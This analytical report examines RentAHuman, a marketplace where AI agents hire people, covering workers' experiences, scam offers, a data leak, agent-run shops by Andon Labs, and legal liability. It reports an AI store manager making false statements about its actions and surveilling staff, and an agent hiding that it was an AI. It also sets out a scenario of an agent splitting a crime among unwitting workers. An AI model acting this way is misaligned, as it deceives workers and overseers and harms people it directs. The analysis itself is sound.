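David Montgomery, the AI engineer in Denver who applied to upvote a post for $1, offered to run errands and take photographs. He also listed Python programming and experience evaluating AI systems. According to The Debrief, which drew on an article in Nature, his profile was among the most viewed on the site, but the messages he received were spam, and some contained dangerous links.

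Montgomery saw a few offers that looked genuine, but none suited him. He applied for several simple tasks and got no replies. The attention his profile got therefore didn't help him much, perhaps because many viewers were journalists or curious visitors with no work to offer. He was also developing a similar site, so he understood the business well but had a stake in how people saw a competitor.

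A small group of scientists had also joined, offering skills in computer science, physics, mathematics, biology and immunology. As of 13 February, less than two weeks after the site opened, no agent had publicly posted a task that required scientific or research skills.

This mismatch is not very surprising. An agent would need a biologist mainly for work with real samples, which are usually in a university or company laboratory that the biologist can't rent out by the hour. Scientists can sell little from home except advice and analysis, which an agent can often get more cheaply from a language model. Fieldwork is easier to buy. YeckehZaare found 30 research fieldwork listings from agents or bots at the end of May, though such work doesn't necessarily require a scientist.

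### Unwanted messages and suspicious downloads

Devby's journalists also spoke to two women who had looked for work on the site in February. One of them, Dasha, had been designing apps and websites since 2018. She offered design, copywriting, fact-checking and help with training AI. She found no projects in five days, and one stranger sent her a private message containing only the word "Sex."

She called the platform a "garbage dump" and thought ordinary freelance sites, or even Reddit, were better places to earn a little money. She said it would make more sense to give AI agents access to those sites than to build a new one for them. Her comparison is useful because she knew the market for her own work, unlike Rogers, who was a reporter trying out errands.

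The second woman, whom the article calls Catherine, had read about someone earning $100 by holding a sign. She paid $9.99 for verification because she could do very little on the site without it. The same day she received an offer of $50 for about half an hour's work. The job was to download a blockchain game, log in through a referral link and enter a code.

Her antivirus program warned that the game was requesting access to her data, and she refused to continue. Two days later, an account with a different name sent her the same offer. A third offer, advertised as being for people who did not understand cryptocurrency, also involved a download, this one related to cryptocurrency.

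Catherine suspected that somebody was collecting a commission for each installation, "or possibly worse". If it was only a commission scheme, workers might lose nothing but time. But a malicious program could steal passwords or cryptocurrency, and workers who had set up a wallet to receive their pay would be especially at risk. An antivirus warning doesn't prove that the program was malicious, since antivirus software sometimes raises false alarms.

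The pay was also a warning sign. The offer was $50 for half an hour, on a site where people were competing to follow a page for $1. A requester with an honest task that anyone could do at home would not have needed to offer so much.

### The email leak

Even people who never received an offer had given RentAHuman their personal details. In March 2026, researchers discovered that a badly configured database on Google's Firebase service let anyone read the email addresses of 187,714 users, according to PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails*. An AI coding assistant reportedly found the flaw within minutes.

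The database also contained the customer numbers that Stripe, the payment company, had assigned to users. Nobody can charge a card with such a number alone. The email addresses are probably more useful to criminals, who would know that the owners had been looking for quick work online. Catherine had received her suspicious offers a month earlier, so the leak is not needed to explain them, but it would let others send similar offers without registering on the site.

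### How typical these experiences were

Rogers, Montgomery, Dasha and Catherine all describe the site's first weeks, when it had many faults. Three of them worked in journalism or technology, and Rogers needed a story as well as a job. Their accounts show several ways RentAHuman could fail a worker, but four accounts are too few to show how often it did.

Rogers also didn't compare RentAHuman with Fiverr or TaskRabbit, where a newcomer without reviews might easily earn nothing in two days. A better test would have been to open new accounts on those sites too, with the same skills and rates, and count the offers from each.

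Christopher Helm, the researcher who downloaded the site's profiles in February, contacted hundreds of users. None had ever got a job, according to Artificial Studio. Some were desperate for work and had paid about $10 a month, hoping agents would see their profiles more often.

How much this proves depends on how many people replied. By 11 March, Tani was claiming 5,500 completed jobs, or about one for every hundred profiles. If one user in a hundred had had a job and 200 randomly chosen users had answered Helm, the chance that none of them had worked would be about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰), which is low, but not low enough to refute Tani's figure.

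However, Helm also concluded that more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. If the same was true in March, there was about one job for every 20 real people. If one person in 20 had worked, it would be almost impossible to get 200 replies and find no one who had done a job. Helm's two findings and Tani's figure could all be right if a small group of workers had done most of the jobs, few people replied, or many of the jobs came after Helm asked.

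Helm may have overestimated the number of duplicate profiles. The leaked database had 187,714 email addresses, which suggests that the site had more real people than he estimated, though still far fewer than the company claimed. Devby's search on 18 February also suggests that the company's count was too high. It found only 56 people from Russia, 26 from Poland and five from Belarus. A new worker may therefore have had much less competition than the site's counter implied, and most of the profiles Helm considered real were nearly empty.

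### Workers who earned money

Some people did better. Pierre Vannier said in the first week that an agent had paid him to check secret keys, and more convincing cases came later in the year. The worker who held the sign in Budapest earned the equivalent of $35 an hour for a job that required no special skill, nearly twice what Rogers had first asked for.

The person who walked in circles in Porto could earn €9 in ten minutes, but the hourly rate for a job like this depends on how far the worker has to travel. Someone who was passing the town hall anyway would have earned the equivalent of €54 an hour. With half an hour's travel each way, the job would take 70 minutes and pay less than €8 an hour.

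Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, who released the lobster in Mexico, was promised the largest fee of these later workers, but he says he never received it.

Unlike Rogers with his flyers, these workers did not have to collect anything from the requester once they had their instructions, so they had nobody to wait for and no meeting place that could change. Jobs without a handover may be the easiest for an agent to manage. Rogers's flower delivery might have worked the same way if he had bought the flowers himself.

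The people who earn most regularly through RentAHuman may now be those in its data-collection programmes, which the company describes on its Y Combinator page as already running. Someone who records household chores for a robotics company every week would have a much different experience from a reporter applying for single errands. Interviews with a few of these workers, along with records of their hours and payments, would be better evidence about the site in late 2026 than any of the February accounts.

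On its December homepage, RentAHuman tells workers it is creating new ways to earn "wherever you call home", but does not say how much they typically earn.

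## Whether the agent is really the employer

Several commentators saw RentAHuman as an early sign of AI directing human labour. Becher described AI as the boss, and HRD, citing MSN, described the employer on the site as software acting on its own instructions. A lawyer writing in JURIST recalled the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who warned forty years ago that a company could lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. The same might happen on the hiring side of RentAHuman, though its workers are people.

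An agent could be a worker's boss in the way a foreman is, even if a person is the real employer. A foreman on a building site tells people what to do all day without having decided what to build or put up the money. The agent can likewise give the instructions, ask how the job is going and approve the payment, so it is understandable to see it as the employer.

### Who did what in three hires

A hire involves at least five acts. Someone sets the aim, writes the task, chooses the worker, judges the result and pays. The table applies this to the lobster release in Mexico, the flowers for Anthropic and the cold drink in Barcelona.

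| Act | Lobster | Flowers | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | The agent, according to its operators | A person promoting a startup, according to Devby | A man called David, according to the listing |
| Writing the task | Probably the agent | Unknown | Probably the agent |
| Choosing the worker | The agent, with a few interventions | Probably the agent | No hire reported |
| Judging the result | The agent, from the operators' descriptions | The worker withdrew | David would have been there |
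| Paying | The operators' money, but the worker said he got none | The worker withdrew | No payment reported |

The lobster's aim is the most disputable entry. The operators said the agent had the idea itself, but they also told Wilkins, "We discuss all things with Lobsty," so the idea may have come up in one of those discussions. The agent's name, Lobsty Klawfman, also made a proposal involving lobsters likely. The operators' account of how the agent chose the worker is easier to believe. They said there were "too many applicants to manage closely", which is a good reason to leave the sorting to software.

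Wilkins recounts that the agent Adi accepted Reece Rogers for the flower job almost immediately. The speed suggests that a program made the decision, but it may have taken the first applicant without comparing him with anyone. Most of what Adi visibly did was send reminders.

An MCP account called "Clawdia" posted the drink listing. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that a person had reviewed it, and they treat it as a possible case of an agent acting on its own. But Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes what is apparently the same listing, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him today". David was to receive the drink, a Pepsi, in person at the door of a members' club. If the listing is true, the agent turned his wish into a task with a time, a place and an estimate of thirty minutes' work, and David could see whether anyone came.

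In these three cases, the agents did most of their work in the middle of the hire. People supplied the money each time and the purpose in at least two cases.

### What the sceptics leave open

Chris Benner, who studies technological change and economic restructuring at the University of California, Santa Cruz, made this objection in the site's first month. According to The Debrief, which drew on Nature's reporting, he said that people had built the agents, instructed them to hire workers, and were paying for the work. He thought the site might be a gimmick or a social commentary that plays on the fear that "computers are going to employ us".

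RentAHuman's own software supports Benner's view. Liteplo published a skill for OpenClaw, a set of instructions that an agent reads to learn how and when to use a service. ClawKit, a directory of such skills, lists it for use "when the user needs something done in the physical world", so an agent that follows this description is acting on a person's need. The 32.7% of February listings that came through the API or MCP are also consistent with Benner's view, because a person may have ordered any of them.

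His point about money is less decisive. A shop manager hires people with somebody else's money, and we still say the manager, not the owner, did the hiring.

The agent's instructions matter more. Suppose the operator of the convention agent that ordered beer had told it only to keep the convention running smoothly. The agent would have had to decide that the convention needed beer, that a person should fetch it, and what to pay. Benner would still be right that the overall aim came from a person, but the worker would be carrying out a specific decision that no person had made.

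Before starting an agent, operators could write down which jobs they expect it to order. Any hire not on the list may well have been the agent's own decision. So far the public has only the operators' recollections, usually given after the hire has attracted attention.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, objected instead that RentAHuman was not markedly different from TaskRabbit, Upwork or Mechanical Turk, and that people could use AI to contract services on any website. He said RentAHuman had "just made it a little easier to hook up your agentic AI system".

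This argument counts against the importance of the site, but agents could still be employers. If Wellman is right, they can hire people without RentAHuman, and the best evidence about them may come from elsewhere.

### An agent that staffed a shop

One example of an agent acting as an employer comes from outside RentAHuman.ai. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, gives AI agents real jobs and businesses to run and publishes what happens. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how the company's office agent, Bengt, got a gym assembled. Using a computer with internet access, a phone and a camera, Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched his progress, paid him and left a good review.

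Andon Labs set the aim, and Bengt apparently did the rest. Unlike the lobster agent, Bengt could also see the work. It couldn't physically assemble a gym, so it decided on its own to hire somebody. That is the kind of hiring RentAHuman promises, although Bengt had few other ways to get the job done.

Bengt didn't tell the worker, Vadim, that it was an AI or that it was watching him, and Andon Labs counts both omissions as mistakes. Vadim had already guessed that Bengt was an AI because on the phone "he sounded like a bot". Vadim told Andon Labs he had no complaints, but the company had just paid him ten times the minimum wage.

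A larger experiment opened in April 2026. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop and had an agent called Luna create, stock and staff it. Luna, which the company built with Claude Sonnet 4.6, could use the company credit card. It had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, though the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, didn't expect much of one. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists the bank account, purchasing, email, the phone system and hiring among the things the agent controls.

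Luna advertised on Indeed and other job sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful. Petersson told Good Morning America that Luna sometimes offered the job after about three minutes, yet rejected people with very good CVs, including some with computer science backgrounds. The rejections may have been sensible, since a computer scientist might soon leave a shop job, but the three-minute offers are harder to defend. Luna hired two people. One of them, Felix Johnson, had been wary because of AI scams, according to Moneywise.

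Petersson said Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise also reports that Andon Labs' staff approve significant purchases. Fortune (2026) reported that the two workers have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so Luna isn't the employer on paper. Staffing the shop was part of Luna's assignment, so people had decided there would be jobs before Luna wrote the advertisements.

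Luna's record as a supervisor is mixed. It failed to schedule any staff for the opening day. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about its actions, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI wrote the summary, which gives few details, so it is weak evidence of how serious these incidents were.

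Later, Andon Labs asked Luna to assess an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Who made this decision depends on the guidance. The judgement was still largely Luna's if Andon Labs only pointed out a rule that Luna had overlooked, but if the company hinted that a warning was too mild, people made the decision and Luna supplied the reasons for it.

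At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the employees ended up checking the decisions of their manager, an AI agent called Mona. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

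Andon Labs, like RentAHuman, benefits from the publicity. But its agents handled more than single errands, the workers got regular pay, and the company published failures as well as successes. These cases make it hard to argue that agents only pass on orders. They also suggest that an agent can do much of a manager's job while depending on people for its purpose, its money and a good deal of common sense.

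### People as sensors and as somebody to blame

The person in charge can also end up working for the agent. In the lobster case, the operators looked at the footage because the agent couldn't, and told it what they saw. Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, argues in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* (Noema, March 2026) that this will become common.

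Bhatt starts from what agents can't observe. A car insurer's agent can open a claim after an accident, but it needs the driver to photograph the damage. A medical agent that suspects a neurological condition can book a brain scan, but the patient has to go to the appointment. Once the agent has the scan, it can compare earlier images, order blood tests and book a specialist without asking her again. Bhatt calls the set of requests an agent can make to a person a "Human API". In his example, a doctor who approves a treatment plan exercises authority, while one whom an agent only asks to check for a fever is "functioning as a thermometer".

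He also worries about people who never agreed to take part. He imagines an agent that needs its user's Social Security number to apply for a credit card. The user is in a meeting, so the agent phones the user's mother, who knows the number and usually answers. He mentions a reported case in which an OpenClaw agent called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. Each call may have taken only a minute or two, but the restaurants' employees gave that time for free.

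People also verify agents' decisions, and Bhatt thinks developers use this approval to shift liability. OpenAI's shopping agent, Operator, chose the goods but handed control back to the user at the checkout. A recruitment agent can rank candidates and ask a manager to approve the top one, and the manager then faces any discrimination claim. If the requests become too frequent, people may approve them without reading, which makes the agent more confident even though nobody really checked its decision.

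Handing over to the buyer at checkout may shift responsibility to them, but it also gives them a last chance to stop a bad purchase, and few people would want an agent that skipped this step. A handover like this works as a check only if the person has enough time and information to refuse. A shopper looking at one basket normally has both, while a moderator with hundreds of flagged posts may not.

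Bhatt proposes several rules:

- Agents should log whom they asked, what they asked and what they did with the answer, and auditors should be able to inspect the logs.
- Each agent should have a "sensing budget", such as a maximum number of questions per hour.
- People whom an agent has profiled should be able to see, correct or delete what it inferred about them.
- Paid workers should know that an AI agent is directing them, receive a minimum rate and be free to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks.
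- If an agent asks for confirmation in order to shift responsibility, its developer should remain accountable.

Some of these rules would need changes before they helped anyone on RentAHuman. An hourly limit of two or three questions would have let through nearly all of Adi's messages, since even the most frequent came about half an hour apart. A minimum hourly rate is hard to apply to a job that pays 50 cents per flyer unless the requester has to estimate how long the job takes. The logs could become a detailed record of who answers quickly and who says yes, which is information Bhatt doesn't want agents to collect. Disclosure seems the most useful rule for this marketplace, because the platform's label for the type of requester has been so unreliable. Even then, a worker would need to know both that the requester is an agent and who is behind it.

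### How an agent without a body could cause harm

AI safety researchers and campaigners have a more serious reason to care about agents that hire people. Semafor noted that safety activists have often argued that a dangerous AI system could pay people to act for it, in response to the common reassurance that such a system can't touch anything.

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, develops this into a scenario for crime. He compares the agent to the planner in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. An agent could hire people to drive a car, move objects and meet others. It could also use their senses, for example by asking someone to smell whether food has gone off. Krook wrongly dates RentAHuman to 2025 and traces it to the founder of Moltbook, but his argument doesn't depend on either claim.

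The argument depends on the agent having money, accounts through which to spend it, willing workers, and tasks that look harmless enough for them to accept. The agent must also have a harmful goal, either from a person or through some failure of its own.

Accounts are easy for an agent to get. On RentAHuman, it can register with a name and an email address. Money is harder to get, and Krook himself assumes that a user hands over card details or a login. Even if the agent's wallet was topped up automatically, the operator could still find the payments on a statement.

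Even suspicious work attracts plenty of applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar found that an offer of $150 for each verified account on a financial platform attracted 35 applications. A listing connected with someone seeking a stand-in for job interviews attracted 72. Not all of these applicants would have done the work. Rogers dropped the flower delivery merely because it was advertising, and Catherine stopped when her antivirus program warned her.

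The platform offers less evidence of tasks that conceal their purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar describe how a scheme might be split between two workers. One creates verified accounts, the other uses them to pose as someone else in professional dealings, and neither knows about the other. That would be possible on RentAHuman, where workers see only their own task. But the real listings they found were rather blunt, and the request for an interview stand-in openly demanded discretion.

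Splitting up a plan also creates a risk for whoever is behind it, because every worker is a potential witness. If each of ten workers independently had a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job, the chance of at least one report would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An agent could reduce this risk by hiring fewer people or making the tasks duller, but it couldn't remove it entirely.

Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish three threats by where the harmful goal comes from. They directly observed people using the platform's automation for abuse. They "partially observed" agents doing things their operators had not approved, based on the coding assistant's listings and Clawdia's order for a drink. Neither example shows that an operator objected, and in the second, David seems to have known exactly where to stand, which suggests he knew about the order. They saw no case of prompt injection,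 in which an attacker takes control of an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads.

So the marketplace makes the physical part of the argument more credible, but offers little evidence about whether agents will form harmful plans. It may not have made abusive work more common either. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs, about twice the share they found on RentAHuman, although the definitions probably differed. An agent would make coordination easier, since it can write to hundreds of workers and wait for weeks without getting tired.

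### Whether AI will create more human work

The company is much more optimistic. In its launch text on Y Combinator's site, it promises a future with "more jobs" and says its mission is to use AI to create them and coordinate workers worldwide.

There is a reasonable economic argument for this. Some jobs are too small to be worth arranging. If a manager spends half an hour finding somebody, explaining the task and checking the photograph, a $10 picture of a shop window costs much more than $10. An agent that arranges such jobs for a few cents each could make thousands of them worthwhile, and people would earn money from work that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

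A job on RentAHuman isn't necessarily a new job. A customer who uses it to hire someone to collect a parcel might otherwise have used TaskRabbit. Luna hired two people at Andon Market, but a shop with a human manager would probably have employed the manager as well as those two workers.

The total amount of work is also small so far. If the average job took half an hour, the 5,500 jobs that Tani claimed by 11 March would come to 2,750 hours, about as much as 13 full-time employees would work in the same five and a half weeks. Even at two hours a job, the total would equal the work of only about 50 full-time employees, on a site with more than half a million profiles.

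Better evidence would include the number of paid hours each month and the share of requesters who would otherwise have ordered nothing. A steady rise in both would support the company, especially if pay was still decent after accounting for workers' travel and waiting time. It would count against the company if most customers had switched from other gig sites. None of this would settle the larger prediction that AI will increase human work overall. Testing that prediction requires comparing the new errands with the jobs AI removes elsewhere, and RentAHuman has no data on those jobs.

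### How long agents will need human bodies

The company's prediction also depends on robots. ABC7 News' *You can hire these humanoid robots to clean your home* (2026) reported that one startup had begun renting out humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. The service was open to selected applicants, and a person operated each robot from a central location with help from AI.

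In this arrangement, a robot is in the room, but a person still operates it. This saves labour only if the robot can work by itself part of the time. If one operator could look after three robots at once, an hour of cleaning would take 20 minutes of human work. That time should fall as the software improves, so household chores may not remain a dependable source of jobs. At $30 an hour, the robot already costs less than RentAHuman's default rate of $50, though few workers can get $50.

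Human workers may keep scattered errands for longer. A robot can spend a whole morning cleaning one home, but for a $10 photograph someone would have to take it to the shop and back, while a human worker may already live nearby. Bhatt goes further and argues that agents' need for information will grow faster than hardware can keep up, but he gives no measurements. Cameras already in place are another alternative to human workers and can provide much of the same information, as Bengt's did while the gym was being put up.

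Other jobs require a person because of rules or other people's expectations, such as collecting registered packages or following an Instagram account. A restaurant owner who pays for an opinion on a new dish wants to know how it tastes to a customer. Better robot hands would not remove the need for a person in any of these jobs. A post office could release packages to machines if it accepted a digital authorisation, but the restaurant owner will presumably want human tasters as long as the customers are human.

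## Who is legally responsible

No legal system treats an AI agent as a person. An agent can't own the money it spends, and a worker who doesn't get paid can't sue it. A contract needs two parties, so when a worker accepts a task posted by an agent, the other party must be a person or a company. A lawyer's July 2026 JURIST article on RentAHuman names three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform.

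### Who the worker's contract is with

The account owner, usually the operator, is most likely to be legally responsible. Someone who buys a drink from a vending machine has a contract with the machine's owner, even though the owner doesn't know about the sale. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews the deal. So the JURIST commentary probably exaggerates when it says that no contract law was written to govern an arrangement like RentAHuman.

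Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent does something the operator didn't want. Suppose the paint company that wanted photographs of a shopfront had allowed its agent to spend $40, and the agent offered one worker $400. The company would say that the agent exceeded its instructions. Air Canada tried a similar defence in Moffatt v. Air Canada, after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and made the airline pay, according to The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who’s Actually Liable?* (2026). By the same reasoning, the paint company would probably owe the $400, since it let the agent make offers and the worker couldn't know the budget. It might not owe the money if the agent had offered $40,000, because courts often refuse to enforce an offer that the other side must have recognised as a mistake.

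Many operators subscribe to an agent that another company runs. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that the provider may owe its customer a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the customer's best interests. The paint company might use this duty to recover the extra money from its agent's provider, but the worker's contract would stay the same. The developer of the underlying model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is even less likely to be a party to the contract, because it sells the use of a model and has no part in the task.

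The worker's practical problem is finding the operator. HRD points out that the developer behind an agent may be anonymous, use computers in another country and pay in cryptocurrency. Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, who released the lobster in Mexico, knew his client only as an agent whose operators used a pseudonym. To sue them for the disputed $270, he would first need their names, and a lawyer would probably cost more than the claim was worth.

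### What the platform's terms can settle

A marketplace can use its terms of service to name the parties to each contract and limit its own liability. RentAHuman's December homepage has no link to such terms and says only that agents can "hire people". The lawyer in JURIST objects to this wording because it does not make clear who intended to enter the contract.

Other marketplaces are more explicit. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, workers were independent contractors, not employees of Amazon or the customer. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* cover Claw Earn, a marketplace where buyers post tasks and pay workers through a blockchain. Its owner, MB Skydis, says it is only a technology platform that doesn't take part in, guarantee or mediate transactions, and it disclaims liability for them.

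RentAHuman could adopt Mechanical Turk's wording fairly easily, but Claw Earn's would fit it badly because RentAHuman holds the money in escrow and its administrators decide disputes. If a requester approved the work and RentAHuman failed to release the payment, the worker would have a claim against RentAHuman for breaking its own promise, even if the contract for the task was with someone else.

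Terms of service normally bind only the people who accepted them, so they wouldn't stop a passer-by from suing if a worker's sign fell on her. Calling someone an independent contractor also doesn't make them one if the facts of the work point to employment.

### Whether exact instructions make someone an employee

Employees, unlike most independent contractors, usually have a right to a minimum wage and to insurance against accidents at work. The JURIST commentary argues that RentAHuman strengthens the case for treating workers as employees. Software that can't make exceptions gives more exact instructions than most bosses do, and the more exactly it specifies a task and the less judgement it leaves to the worker, the more the relationship resembles employment.

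The commentary builds on the company without people that Meir Dan-Cohen imagined in his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*. The company hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own stock until it has no owners, and Dan-Cohen argued that corporate law wouldn't prevent this. The lawyer concludes that we should judge an arrangement by who really controls it, whatever the documents say.

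The comparison is limited because Dan-Cohen's company would still be a legal person that workers could sue, and an agent on RentAHuman is not. If an operator registered a company and let an agent run it, workers could sue the company, though it might have no money to pay them.

Exact instructions don't necessarily make a customer an employer. A customer who orders an oak table exactly 80 centimetres wide doesn't employ the carpenter, because the customer has specified the result and left the method to the carpenter. An order for ten product photographs of a certain size is similar. Agents that run on language models can also make exceptions, since they can read a worker's explanation and accept a different photograph.

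Holding a sign is closer to employment, because the requester in Budapest decided where the worker stood, for how long, and what the sign said. But the job lasted only two hours, and the worker could have ignored it without losing anything.

People who are free to refuse work may still have employment rights. In Uber BV v Aslam in 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, although they chose when to log in. In British law, a "worker" in this sense falls between an employee and an independent contractor. The court's main reason was Uber's tight control over routes, fares and access to the app. Other courts have decided differently. According to JURIST, an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and France's highest court reversed its earlier position in July 2025 after Uber changed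 its app.

A person who takes one photograph for $10 has a weak claim to be an employee, at least under tests that centre on control. Someone who follows detailed instructions to record household chores every week for one of RentAHuman's data-collection programmes has a much stronger claim. A person who holds signs every weekend for different customers is harder to classify, because each customer controls only a few hours of work, and the platform stays the same but may give few instructions.

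### California's ABC test

California, where RentAHuman is based, uses a stricter test for most questions about wages. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves all three of these points:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B.** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C.** The worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

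A software startup that pays someone to stand on a San Francisco corner with its sign could easily prove part B of the test, because street advertising isn't its usual business. Part A is doubtful if the startup or its agent dictates the corner, the hours and the text. Part C is the hardest to prove, since few people run a sign-holding business, and the startup must prove all three parts. Hiring someone for a one-off job doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because a person who does a job once is unlikely to have a business doing it.

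RentAHuman would have trouble with part B of California's ABC test if a court considered it the hiring company. Part B requires the work to be outside the hiring company's usual business, and RentAHuman sells sign campaigns. The company might instead rely on an exemption for referral agencies, which connect customers with independent providers. The exemption has many conditions, including that providers can turn down jobs without a penalty. It covers errands and photography but excludes delivery and courier work, so photographing a shop and delivering a parcel could fall under different tests. For exempt work, California courts use an older test that weighs many factors, above all the right to control how the work is done.

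### What the EU's Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to make such claims easier to bring. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, national law must presume that the person is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The presumption applies only to work done from 2 December 2026, and member states don't have to apply it in tax, criminal or social security cases.

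The Directive also regulates how platforms use software to manage people, and many of these rules protect the self-employed too:

- A platform must tell people which automated systems affect them and what the main criteria are.
- It may not use such systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.
- A human being must make any decision to suspend or close an account.
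- If the platform refuses payment because of an automated decision, it must give written reasons by the day the refusal takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must get an answer within two weeks.

Self-employed people who sell their services to consumers may not have the right to reasons and a review, because the article granting that right excludes anyone who counts as a business user under another EU law.

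The Directive applies to work done anywhere in the EU, regardless of RentAHuman's San Francisco address. The sign-holder in Budapest and the person who walked in circles in Porto would both meet this location requirement. But the service must also meet four conditions to count as a "digital labour platform".

| Condition | Does RentAHuman meet it? |
|---|---|
| It operates at least partly at a distance, by electronic means | Yes |
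| It provides the service at a customer's request | Yes, since one-off requests count |
| Organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of the service | Probably |
| The service involves automated monitoring or decision-making | Probably, though some of the software belongs to customers |

According to the Directive's introductory notes, organising work means playing at least a significant role in matching customers with workers, and can also include processing payments. A website that only displays offers or available people isn't covered. RentAHuman could argue that it only runs a noticeboard, because on its December homepage customers choose a worker themselves or "let your AI agent make the match". However, it also holds the money, settles disputes and automatically rejects the remaining applicants when a bounty is full. In his founder's profile on Y Combinator's site, Liteplo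 writes of enabling agents to "allocate and orchestrate global labor". A court would probably find that RentAHuman does more than run a noticeboard.

The condition about automated decisions is less straightforward. The European Union's definition covers software that makes or supports decisions about recruitment and access to jobs, such as an agent's choice among applicants, even if the platform doesn't own the software. But the platform must explain those decisions, and RentAHuman may not know why a customer's agent preferred one applicant to another.

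The presumption of employment applies between the worker and the platform, but most of the instructions on RentAHuman come from requesters and their agents. Even if the Directive covers RentAHuman, a worker could have trouble showing that RentAHuman directed the work. The Directive seems to have been written for companies like Uber, which direct workers through their own software.

### The missed deadline

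Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that, as of 1 December, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) puts the final number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which notes that Hungary isn't among them. On 2 November, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had recently still been asking the government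 for a draft.

Countries that missed the deadline risk fines, but fines don't immediately help a worker in Budapest. A directive is addressed to governments, so a person generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law gives them the right. It may still influence a case, because courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. Stawiska also reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Under its own terms, the Directive is not a valid reason to reduce the protection workers already have.

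### An invented accident

Suppose the paint company in Ohio now wants an old banner removed from the hardware shop's wall. Its agent has only a cropped photograph and writes, "Take down the banner beside the door. A stepladder is enough." The banner hangs four metres up. The worker climbs to the top step, reaches for the banner, falls and breaks her wrist. The banner's metal rail breaks the shop's window.

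If she is the paint company's employee, workers' compensation insurance should pay her medical costs and part of her lost wages. She doesn't have to prove fault, and in return she normally can't sue her employer for negligence.

If she is an independent contractor, she would probably have to sue the paint company for negligence. She would need to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused her injury and losses. She could point out that nobody checked the listing and that the company let an agent order work at a height it couldn't judge.

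The company would argue that it couldn't have foreseen the agent's mistake. Krook considers foreseeability the main obstacle to holding users responsible in negligence, because agents make so many decisions on their own. It seems a smaller obstacle here, because courts generally ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact chain of events. A fall is an obvious risk of sending someone up a ladder with the wrong information.

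The worker's own conduct may be a bigger problem for her claim, because she could see how high the banner was when she arrived and was free to leave. Many US states reduce a person's compensation by their share of the blame, and refuse it if they were mostly at fault.

She could also sue RentAHuman, but Section 230, a US law, usually protects websites from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. A listing from a customer's agent would probably count as a user's post. She would have a better chance if RentAHuman had itself been careless, perhaps by designing the job or ignoring complaints about the same account.

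A claim against the model's developer would be the most difficult. The AI Downside explains that in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a US federal judge treated a chatbot as a product and let claims over a death go ahead. The judge did not find the company liable. The worker would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the bad description. The developer could blame the cropped photograph, the paint company's instructions or the software around the model. AI companies' terms often limit their liability to customers, but they would not normally bind the worker, who never accepted them.

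Europe has no special law for such cases either, since the EU dropped its planned AI Liability Directive in 2025. But the EU does have a new product liability directive that expressly includes software, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026.

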